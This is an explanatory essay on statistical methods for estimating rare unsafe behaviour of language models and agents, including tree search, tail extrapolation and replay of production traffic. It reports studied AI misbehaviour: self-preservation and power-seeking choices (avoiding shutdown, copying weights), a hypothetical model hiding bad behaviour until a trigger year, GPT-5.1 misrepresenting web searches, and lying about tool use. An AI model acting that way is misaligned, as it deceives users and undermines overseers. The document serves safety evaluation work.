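Lin and colleagues argue that testers should search for unsafe trajectories instead of sampling them. Their program, BOA, treats an agent's possible behaviour as a tree. It extends each branch a few tokens at a time, has a judge rate how safe the result looks, and carries out the agent's tool calls in a simulated environment. It explores widely at first, then concentrates on the branches that look most dangerous.

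No program can explore the whole tree, so BOA sets a likelihood threshold. A trajectory of n tokens is in the search only if its probability is at least ε times the average probability of the first n tokens in runs of that length or more, where ε is a small number that the tester chooses. The safety score S is the share of probability that falls on safe trajectories within this set:

S = (total probability of safe trajectories above the threshold)/(total probability of all trajectories above the threshold)

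So 1 − S is the violation probability *given that* the trajectory is above the threshold, which generally differs from q(c). If the trajectories above the threshold have a total probability of A, and a fraction r of the probability below it belongs to violations, then

q(c) = A(1 − S) + (1 − A)r

For instance, if A is 0.6, S is 0.99 and r is 0.2, then q(c) is 8.6%, rather than the 1% you would infer from the safety score.

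A can be small. An agent that makes 100 choices, each between an option with a probability of 90% and one with a probability of 10%, will pick the unlikely option about ten times in a typical run. With ε = 0.0001, only runs with eight or fewer unlikely choices are above the threshold, and they make up 32% of all runs. The average probability is high because the few runs with almost no unlikely choices are each far more probable than the rest. If violations happened only in runs with nine or more unlikely choices, S would be 1, while q(c) could be as high as 68%.

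For the same reason, a completed search that finds nothing unsafe proves only that no single unsafe trajectory has a probability above the threshold. A billion different violations with a probability of one in 10 billion each would add up to 10%. If BOA does find unsafe trajectories, the sum of the probabilities of the distinct ones is a lower bound on q(c), provided the judge is right about them and the environment is deterministic.

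Lin and colleagues ran BOA on four open models and 72 agent tasks, with a limit of ten minutes per task. On the tasks where every model's single greedy run was safe, Llama-3.1-70B had an average score of 0.88, so the search found unsafe behaviour that the greedy runs had missed. Over all the tasks, Llama-3.1-70B averaged 0.52 and Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.53. These figures reflect the choice of tasks, many of which Lin and colleagues picked because the models' greedy runs disagreed on them. It's unclear how closely the scores follow the formal definition. The experimental section describes the score as the fraction of explored trajectories that were safe, and without probability weights that fraction would be lower because the search favours dangerous branches.

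### When the contexts are rare

All these methods estimate q(c) for a fixed context c. Averaging the estimates over m contexts sampled from D gives an estimate of V, but even if each q(c) were known exactly, that estimate would have variance Var(q)/m because the contexts are sampled. If the assistant fails every time on some mailboxes, the tester still has to find those mailboxes.

Importance sampling works for contexts too. The tester draws contexts from a distribution D′ in which dangerous ones are common, and weights each violation by D(c)/D′(c). If the tester raises the email assistant's whole-inbox sessions from 5% of the sample to half and gives each a weight of 0.1, the relative error with 100,000 runs falls from 9% to 5%. The tester can calculate this weight because they know how common whole-inbox sessions are. Sampling the bad mailboxes within that category more often would require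 the probability of each mailbox, which nobody can calculate from a log of past sessions.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was the first paper to set out this problem formally for language models. It avoided the obstacle by specifying the input distribution exactly. It used eight distributions, such as random strings of English words or Python code, in which each token is drawn independently with a known probability. The models were tiny transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with one, two or four layers. A "violation" occurred when the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token. Since the models ran at temperature 0, each input either always produced that token or never did, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

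For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They obtained the true values from about 4.3 billion random inputs, although the rarest tokens would occur only about four times in that many. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for plain sampling to produce most of the target tokens even once.

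Importance sampling, one of the two kinds of method compared, searches for inputs that lead to the target token. One version raised the probability of each input token according to how much it increased the target's score, treating the tokens separately. The other changed the input one token at a time, so it could account for combinations of tokens.

Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often that activity would reach the region that produces the target. It doesn't need any of those inputs to produce the target. The better of its two versions splits each recorded state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so it can combine every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 observations into about 4 billion artificial ones. The simpler version assumes that the gap between the target's score and the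 highest score follows a normal distribution.

Both versions of importance sampling scored better than the better form of activation extrapolation. That form beat the normal approximation, which was barely better than guessing a constant. The version of importance sampling that treats tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the version that changes one token at a time worked better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. The scoring rule penalized underestimates more than overestimates, at 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates with a curve they had fitted to known true probabilities, which a tester would not have for a real rare event.

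The argument for activation extrapolation is that search cannot find some events. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers. Hilton gives a more worrying example, a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, a tester would have to write convincing documents about 2032. Examining the model's internals might reveal the condition without such documents.

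This is still mostly a hope. In the talk, given in October 2025, Hilton conjectured that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method based on the model's internal structure can do at least as well, though someone may have to point that structure out to it. ARC had a method that beat sampling on a one-layer network with random weights, and thought it was close to one for several layers. Hilton expects trained models to be much harder. The original comparison also left out more advanced sampling methods. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post about the paper, these might have beaten both forms of importance sampling, but the team didn't build them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

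*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) returns to trained transformers. It describes a rare-event sampler that works on the model's internal activity instead of its text, because text consists of separate tokens and can't be changed gradually. The sampler estimates how much probability lies in the region that produces the rare event, which a single example wouldn't show.

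None of these methods for rare inputs yet covers an assistant in ordinary use. Wu and Hilton note that their inputs consist of independent tokens. They also note that a filter could easily block a single bad token, whereas the concerning behaviours involve long outputs and actions.

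## Extrapolating from a test set to deployment volume

We can know q(c) for every context in a test set without knowing how the policy behaves in contexts too rare to appear there. A kind of context that occurs once in ten million messages has a 0.01% chance of appearing in a test set of 1,000, but it would appear about 300 times a day in a deployment that handles 3 billion messages daily.

The highest q(c) among 1,000 contexts is usually higher than the highest among 100. A tester can measure how fast this maximum rises with the number of test contexts, and Jones and colleagues extrapolate the rise to numbers of contexts that nobody has tested.

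### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

They begin by estimating q(c) for each test context and converting it to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log q)

The score rises with q and stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so an extrapolated score can never imply a probability above 1. They then rank the contexts. In a test of 1,000, about one context in 1,000 should reach the highest score, and about one in 100 should reach the tenth highest. Writing S(ψ) for the share of contexts with scores above ψ, they fit a line through the ten highest scores by least squares:

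log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer contexts reach higher scores. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one context in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Undoing the conversion, q = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))), gives the forecast for the worst-context risk, the highest q(c) among n deployment contexts.

For example, suppose the top 1-in-100 context has a q of 0.0001 and the top 1-in-1,000 context has a q of 0.001. Their scores are −2.22 and −1.93, so the score rises by 0.29 for each tenfold increase in rarity. Two more steps lead to −1.36 at 1 in 100,000, which is a q of about 0.02. In ordinary powers of ten, each step multiplies the exponent by three quarters:

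| One context in | Exponent of q | q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | −1.27 | 0.05 |
| 1 billion | −0.53 | 0.29 |

If q itself had kept growing tenfold, it would have reached 1 at one in a million and then become impossible.

The same line also shows how common dangerous contexts are, and here about one context in 100 billion has a q above 0.5. Jones and colleagues forecast aggregate risk (the chance of at least one violation) by simulating a deployment. They take q(c) from the test for common contexts and from the line for rarer ones.

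### Why the tail might be straight

Extreme value theory is the statistics of maxima, such as the highest flood in a century. Its main theorem is similar to the central limit theorem for averages. If the rescaled maximum of many independent draws approaches a fixed distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. In the Gumbel family, the share of contexts scoring above a given level falls roughly exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share plotted against the level is roughly a straight line.

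The reason to expect this family is an analogy with language-model training, where the logarithm of the average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing used. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct text, and −log q is the same quantity for a harmful output. Jones and colleagues reason that searching more contexts for the highest q is also a kind of optimization, so it may follow a similar law. This analogy is a reason to try a linear fit, but it doesn't prove that the line continues.

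The tail of a distribution in the Gumbel family isn't always exactly straight. For example, normally distributed scores belong to this family, but their tail bends. A line through their 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 levels would put the 1-in-100,000 level at 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, but the correct value is 4.3.

### Tests on Claude models

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries about each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological hazards. They removed queries that already contained the key term of the answer. They then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 test queries and compared them with the highest q(c) among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each.

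For most of this work they used proxies for q(c). One was the probability of a fixed sentence containing the hazardous information, which can be computed exactly in a single pass through the model. Another was the probability of the sentence's key term, given the words before it. They compared the line, which is fitted to only the top ten test scores, with a log-normal forecast, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

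| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest q(c), average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest q(c), share of underestimates | 34% | 72% |
| Share of contexts above a threshold, average log error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, average log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means the forecast is typically off by a factor of about 50, and 2.4 means a factor of about 250. Raising the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries lowered the line's error for the highest q(c) from about 2.0 to 1.3 but barely reduced the log-normal forecast's error. The line also underestimates less often, which matters because an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

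Across the range of test and deployment sizes, the forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. (The log-normal method's rate of underestimates is also 72%, by coincidence.) The paper's introduction gives a figure of 86%, as does a summary by Jones and colleagues on Anthropic's website, but that figure is for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. A test set of 900 is one of the more favourable sizes, so 72% is a better guide to the method's overall accuracy.

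The 72% is less reassuring given that the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If 72% of the forecasts were wrong by at most one power of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three on average, so some forecasts were too far off to be useful.

Some of the forecast error came from which queries happened to be sampled for the test set. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from many test sets, the error for the share of contexts above a threshold fell from 0.80 to 0.38. A developer with only one test set can't average out this error.

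A smaller experiment, closer to actual use, sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest value in the test would also be the highest in deployment. When q(c) stayed below 0.5 in the test but exceeded it in deployment, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. These errors are much smaller than 1.7, partly because the probabilities were larger, since a forecast can't be more than about three times too high if the true value is 0.3.

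Forecasts of power-seeking had mixed results. Jones and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights or important information elsewhere. The system prompts, drawn from a pool of 100,000, were for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and q(c) was the probability of choosing the misaligned option. The line's forecast of the highest q(c) was wrong by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. But in some cases the test set already included a prompt with q(c) above 0.5. In the others, where a developer would need a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the line's advantage was smaller. The line was much better than the log-normal method at predicting how common prompts with q(c) above 0.5 would be, with a log error of 1.05 against 4.10. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's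 answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour on open-ended tasks.

Anthropic has since replaced all these models. The results are still evidence about the forecasting method, but not about how current assistants behave.

### Forecasting without a line

Hazardous information can appear in many wordings, so the probability of one fixed sentence may be a poor proxy for q(c). Angell and colleagues replace it with importance-sampling estimates of q(c) itself. They also do without the line. If F(τ) is the share of test contexts whose q(c) is at most τ, then for n new independent contexts

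P(highest q(c) > τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

A test of this extrapolation used 7,725 paraphrases, 25 for each of 309 harmful requests. A random 30% formed the test set and the other 70% the deployment set. The predictions were close to the results on the deployment set at a range of thresholds.

This was a fairly easy test of the method. The deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast across factors of up to 900. The split was also random, so a typical request had seven or eight of its paraphrases in the test set and the rest in the deployment set. This made the "unseen" queries new wordings of requests already in the test set. Keeping all the paraphrases of a request in the same set would have shown whether the method works for new requests.

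The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the worst context in the test. Suppose 5 of about 2,318 test paraphrases have a q above 0.1. The chance that at least one of 1,000 new ones does is about 88%. If no test paraphrase exceeds 0.1, the formula gives a chance of zero for any number of new contexts, but that test result is compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance of up to 73% for 1,000 new ones. The line is meant to extend the forecast beyond the worst tested context.

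The two methods could be combined, as Angell and colleagues suggest, by using their estimates of q(c) as the scores for the line. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a similar role for its sampler. That is less straightforward, because the sampler estimates how often random inputs make a particular token the model's top choice, not how often one fixed context leads to a violation.

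### How much ten points can support

The highest of 1,000 test contexts stands for the 1-in-1,000 level, but its true rarity is a matter of luck. In one test out of ten, it will be either rarer than 1 in 19,500 or more common than 1 in 334. In the worked example, doubling or halving the q of the 1-in-1,000 context has these effects:

| q of the 1-in-1,000 context | Forecast q at 1 in 100,000 | Contexts with q above 0.5, at 3 billion a day |
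|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.006 | one in 2,700 years |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | one a month |
| 0.002 | 0.06 | eight a day |

A fit through ten points is more stable than a line through two, but in a test of 1,000 contexts the ten points cover only one factor of ten in rarity. Going from 1,000 contexts to 3 billion means extrapolating over six and a half factors of ten, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues covered at most three. They write that forecasting for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation than they tested, which seems optimistic.

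Forecasts from ten points also tend to be too high, even when the tail is perfectly straight. The fit treats the highest of 1,000 contexts as 1 in 1,001, but its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 1,780, which is partly why the line climbs too fast. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) report in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the average forecast from 44 test inputs for 891 deployment inputs equals the value expected for a deployment 2.7 times as large. They derive corrections that remove this bias but leave much of the scatter. The bias may help explain why the forecasts on Claude models were too high more often than too low.

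Noise in the estimates of q(c) also tends to make the forecast too high. If all 1,000 contexts had a q of 1%, and the tester sampled 100 answers from each, the highest estimate would be 5% or more in 97% of tests. The ten highest estimates would seem to form a rising tail, and the line would forecast even higher values, although every true value is 1%. Sampling again from the ten contexts with the highest estimates, and using only the new answers, would remove most of this error.

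### Contexts unlike any in the test

In their online summary, Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting the temperature further down. The comparison suggests how the method can fail. In summer, many lakes have a warm upper layer of nearly constant temperature, and the water below it turns cold abruptly. Measurements taken only in the upper layer would not reveal this drop.

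The equivalent for the email assistant is a mailbox feature that occurs in 1 in 10,000 contexts and causes a wrongful deletion every time. A test of 1,000 contexts has a 90% chance of including no mailbox with this feature. The tester might then fit the line from the worked example and forecast a q of 0.02 at 1 in 100,000, when the true value is 1. A better statistical method wouldn't help, because the ordinary mailboxes contain no trace of the feature.

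Something similar may happen with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from the WildChat conversations and scored each by the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts, made from 250 others, was too low by a factor of about 60.

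This is the opposite of the usual error on the Claude models, and the difference in queries may explain it. Each of the earlier forecasts used queries about one substance, all written by one model from the same instructions. Real users' prompts are more varied, so a small sample is more likely to miss a whole kind of prompt. A tail that bends upwards would also make forecasts too low, and the result alone doesn't show which was the cause. The first word of a reply is also a narrow measure of harm, but a method that fails on it can hardly be called reliable on natural prompts.

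Schwarzer and Niekum respond by changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the line's forecast error. In a game where a small model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A model trained against a score may learn to misbehave in ways the score doesn't detect, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply. In a harder version of the game, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

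### Independent contexts from one distribution

The forecasts also assume that contexts are drawn independently. Jones and colleagues ensured this by having a model write each query separately, but real contexts often come in clusters. If every context in a deployment occurs ten times, a million sessions contain only 100,000 distinct contexts. In the worked example, the worst of these would have a q of about 0.02 instead of 0.05, but it would occur in ten sessions. Clustering within the test set is more harmful. If the ten highest scores all come from paraphrases of one request, the line effectively depends on a single observation.

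Finally, the test contexts must come from the same distribution as the deployment contexts. Jones and colleagues drew both from one pool and did not study what happens when the distributions differ. The line is especially sensitive to this assumption because it depends on the rarest contexts, and two distributions can be almost identical overall but have very different tails.

A tester who can specify the distribution exactly may not need to extrapolate. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts by converting random numbers into tokens. They keep the prompts with the most severe results, produce variations on them, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach events with a probability of one in 1,000. The method estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce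 extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the probabilities apply to the artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say they are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. Estimating that requires contexts that resemble those of real users, which Jones and colleagues suggest taking from past usage or a small beta test.

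## Where a context distribution can come from

John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described the *operational profile*, a list of what users ask a program to do and how often, as a source of realistic test inputs. For one telephone service, Musa (1999) puts answered voice calls without a pager at 18% of operations, unanswered ones at 17% and fax calls at 15%. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) recommends drawing test cases at random in proportions like these, because the failure rate at the end of testing should then match the rate in the field.

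Testing in these proportions also puts the most effort into the most common uses. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, counts this as an advantage if a deadline cuts testing short. The advantage is smaller when the danger comes from unusual requests, as with the email assistant, where whole-inbox sessions are 5% of use but cause 89% of the violations.

A failure rate measured under one profile may not hold under another. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, works through a small program with a shared opening and two branches, each ten lines long. Suppose testers send 99% of runs down the left branch and 1% down the right, but users split evenly. The right branch then runs 50 times as often as it did in testing. If faults are equally likely in every line, the upper limit on the failure probability rises by a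 factor of

(10 × 1 + 10 × 0.5/0.99 + 10 × 0.5/0.01)/30 ≈ 17

If the testers had split their runs evenly, the limit would have stayed the same however users divided theirs. A language model has no such branches to balance, because every context passes through much the same calculation. Testers therefore can't count lines to find the contexts they have neglected.

Nobody can list an assistant's contexts and their frequencies the way Musa did for telephone calls, so testers have to get sample contexts from somewhere. Every source leaves something out.

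### Hand-written benchmarks

A benchmark of harmful requests contains the requests its writers thought dangerous. It usually counts each request once, however often users make it, and it leaves out the ordinary requests that make up most use. Models can often recognise benchmark questions as tests and may behave differently as a result.

Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often fail to say what quantity this rate estimates. They want each study to specify what counts as success, the distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. Two rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and the measurements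 are accurate. They liken a comparison of mismatched rates to a medical study that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one, a flaw that enrolling more patients wouldn't fix.

Comparing one attack's success on a single attempt with another's best result from many attempts is the same kind of mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature on 100 harmful requests and found that the average single-attempt success rate stayed mostly flat, except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual requests became much more varied. Two settings can therefore have the same single-attempt rate and quite different rates after 50 attempts.

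The mix of requests also affects how well the judge performs. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (testing by deliberate attack). They then applied eight automatic judges to the same answers from two open models, using the 520 requests of AdvBench, the dataset that the papers reused most. For one attack, the measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two judges disagreed about which model was weaker:

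| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes that the annotator found on Llama-3, and 14 of those 16 were answers to misinformation requests. With fewer such requests in the dataset, the same classifier would have looked more sensitive. OpenAI Moderation went wrong differently, mostly by flagging refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A sensitivity or specificity measured on one set of contexts may therefore not hold on another, even if the judge and the policy stay the same. (The human labels come from a single annotator, so they are a reference point rather than the truth.)

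### Prompts selected for past failures

OpenAI also tests its models on what it calls challenging prompts, which are real messages from users that led earlier models to misbehave. They come from actual use, but only from the part of it that went wrong. Williams and colleagues give the unsafe rates for GPT-5.4 on these prompts and in ChatGPT traffic after release:

| Category | Unsafe on hard prompts | Unsafe per 100,000 production turns | Ratio of the rates |
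|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 276 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 182 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

Violence looks like a bigger problem than sexual content on the hard prompts, but unsafe sexual content was eight times as common as unsafe violent content in production. The last two categories had no unsafe answers on the hard prompts but did have some in production.

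Some of this follows from the arithmetic of selection. Suppose a tester collects every context in which a policy fails and runs the same policy on them again. A context's chance of being in the collection is proportional to q(c), so the expected violation rate on the collection is

E[q²]/V = V + Var(q)/V

For the email assistant, whose V is 0.11%, this comes to 1.8%, about 16 times V. If q(c) were 0.0001 in every context, the selected contexts would have the same violation rate as the rest. If the policy always failed in one context out of 10,000 and never elsewhere, the selected contexts would have a violation rate of 100%, or 10,000 times V. The ratio depends on how unevenly the risk is spread across contexts, and there is no reason to expect the spread to be the same for harassment as for violence.

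Earlier models also failed on OpenAI's prompts, and a developer may have since fixed those particular failures. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the unsafe rate for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to 0.0% on the hard prompts, but only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 turns in production.

Musa and Ackerman let testers depart from the operational profile by cutting repetitive tests to save time, and then convert the test rate into a field rate with a single factor, which is two in their example. No single factor would work for GPT-5.4, given the ratios in the table. Williams and colleagues instead fitted a separate line for each category to the logarithms of the two rates for three earlier models. The estimates for GPT-5.4 were off by at most a factor of about two in seven categories, though rates in several of these had barely changed since GPT-5.2, which made them easier to predict. For the two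 categories with no unsafe answers, the estimates were far too low, at 0.7 per 100,000 turns for non-violent wrongdoing and 0.1 for extremism.

Hard prompts don't reliably show even the direction of a change in the production rate. Across three successive releases, the production rate for a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The rate on hard prompts moved in the same direction in seven of these cases and in the opposite direction in three. In the other three, all for extremism, it stayed at zero.

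They are still an efficient way to check whether a known kind of failure persists. A thousand of the violence prompts would produce about 170 unsafe answers from GPT-5.4, whereas a thousand ordinary turns would produce 0.14 on average.

### Model-generated users, and the trouble with wording

A language model can also play the user. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, generates whole conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. It can create situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. But the conversations reflect what its designers chose to look for, and they don't show how often such situations arise.

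This may affect the ranking of models less than it affects the rates. Sheahan and Carroll compared Petri's published scores for 11 models with the rates at which the same models misbehaved on WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. The agreement is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary faults, such as excessive compliance or made-up facts, may account for much of Petri's overall score. If so, the agreement is little evidence about the serious misbehaviour that Petri was built to find.

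A tester could try to make generated contexts more realistic by listing the topics that users raise, estimating how common each one is, and having a model write requests in those proportions. But q(c) can vary enormously within a topic, as Angell and colleagues found with their paraphrases. The request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, which reached 28% on Llama-3.1-8B, varied just as much on other models. On Phi-4, its estimated q(c) was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the riskiest of the 25 rewordings. On Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.02% to 45%. The request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, which had an estimated q(c) of zero on Qwen2.5-7B, reached 14% in a version with the word "degrade".

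These are the riskiest of 25 versions, so they exaggerate the effect of a typical rewording, and the models are small. Even so, a single version with a high enough q(c) can make the average high. If users of Llama-3.1-8B were equally likely to use each of the 25 rewordings of the xenophobia request, the model's violation probability would be at least 28%/25, or 1.1%, even if the other 24 never led to a violation. That is more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

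The tester needs to know both how many users ask about a topic, say 1%, and how they phrase their requests. A model that writes all the requests from one set of instructions probably won't reproduce the variety in users' phrasing. Angell and colleagues worked with fixed sets of questions, and they describe a realistic model of ordinary users as an extremely valuable next step. It is simpler to use requests that people actually wrote.

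### Public chat logs

WildChat contains a million conversations recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In return, they explicitly agreed to let the researchers collect their conversations and publish them with identifying details removed.

People who know that their conversations will be published may leave out sensitive matters. The conversations are also old and mostly short. In a sample of about 100,000, Sheahan and Carroll found that about 67% had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The conversations contain little that resembles an agent working through someone's mailbox.

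Outsiders usually can't check how much this matters because they have no production data to compare with, but Williams and colleagues did. Their mean multiplicative error over all the categories they tracked was 2.44× with WildChat and 1.75× with recent production conversations. Estimates from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

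An error of 2.44× is small next to the differences between categories, whose rates span four orders of magnitude, so WildChat can separate common failures from rare ones. Successive models usually differ by much less. In 14 of 27 comparisons of disallowed content, the production rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5 from one release to the next, which helps explain why the choice between two models was only modestly better than a guess. Some errors were also much larger than the mean. In Sheahan and Carroll's version of the test, with five models, a range that covered 95% of the predictions had to allow for errors of up to 11× in either direction.

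WildChat did worst on the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, such as lying about tool use. They report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the others. That is hard to reconcile with their mean error of 3.6× for misaligned behaviour, which covers eight categories, including these six. Perhaps they calculated the two figures differently. A separate statistical score was also significantly worse for the agentic categories, so WildChat does seem to do worse on them, though how much worse is unclear.

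Old conversations can still reveal new failures. GPT-5.1 had a new habit of using its web search as a calculator while behaving as though it had looked something up. This happened at a similar rate on WildChat and in deployment, even though the WildChat conversations were recorded long before the model existed, presumably because some of those users had asked for calculations. It is unclear whether WildChat works as well for other developers' models, since its contributors were all talking to OpenAI's.

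### Choices inside production data

Recent production traffic is the closest available match to future use, and the developer can replay it with a new model before release. But someone has to decide which conversations to include, how to weight them and which weeks to cover, and different choices give different distributions.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats and any use by employees, by business customers on the Enterprise plan, or through the Codex coding agent or the API. The data therefore includes no sessions from, for example, an email assistant that another company built on GPT-5.4 through the API. They also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. They list no exclusion by language, though a judge that works badly in some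 languages would have a similar effect. They describe their rates as most representative of this filtered slice.

If a share e of sessions is missing, the overall violation probability is

V = (1 − e) × V(included) + e × V(excluded)

Suppose the included sessions have a violation probability of 0.01%, and 30% of all sessions are excluded. If the excluded sessions are equally risky, V is also 0.01%. If they are ten times as risky, V is 0.037%. Users may well choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so we shouldn't assume the risks are equal. A larger sample of the included sessions can't show whether they are, because it contains no information about V(excluded).

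A context distribution also depends on how contexts are weighted, which is a less visible choice. Williams and colleagues draw user turns uniformly, so a conversation with 40 user messages is 40 times as likely to be drawn from as a conversation with one. Suppose 90% of an email assistant's users have 10 sessions a month, each with a violation probability of 0.01%, and the other 10% have 200 sessions a month at 0.1%. The heavy users account for 69% of sessions. A session drawn uniformly from all sessions has a violation probability of 0.072%, but if we first draw a user uniformly and then one of that user's sessions, the probability is only 0.019%. The session-weighted figure is the right one for predicting the number of incidents, while the user-weighted figure is better for describing the typical user's risk per session. The two agree only if the average risk of a session is the same for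 heavy and light users.

The time window also matters. A long window covers seasonal changes, such as school terms, while a short recent one is closer to the traffic the next model will receive. Williams and colleagues sampled from 14 weeks of traffic for GPT-5 and from two weeks for GPT-5.4. They initially preferred long windows for forecasting but later thought recent data might be better. In the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may account for some of this. If two models are compared using data from different months, some of the difference in their rates could therefore be due to the timing.

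An average over all sessions can hide a group of users with a much higher risk. Suppose 2% of an email assistant's sessions are in a language it handles badly. The violation probability is 0.2% in those sessions and 0.01% in the rest. The overall probability is then only 0.014%, but the small group accounts for 29% of the violations. A random sample of 100,000 sessions would include about 2,000 from this group, with four violations among them on average. If four were observed in 2,000 sessions, the 95% interval for the group's violation probability would be 0.05% to 0.5%.

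Oversampling helps here, as it did with the whole-inbox sessions. If 20,000 of the 100,000 sessions come from the small group, about 40 violations should appear there, and the reweighted overall estimate is also slightly more precise. This works only if the tester can identify the group. A user's language is easy to detect in a log, but their age or state of mind often isn't, and removing identifying details to protect privacy may also remove the information needed to identify the group.

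## Forecasting violation rates by replaying past conversations

A developer who has logs of recent conversations can test how a new model would have replied to them. OpenAI does this before some of its releases, using a method called Deployment Simulation that it published in June 2026. The developer can use the results to forecast how often each kind of violation will occur in use, and so can check the forecasts against real traffic after release.

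### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent traffic with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and remove everything after it. What remains is a *prefix*.
2. Have the unreleased model, the candidate, write the next response to each prefix.
3. Run an automated audit over these responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
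4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader prompt for each kind, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

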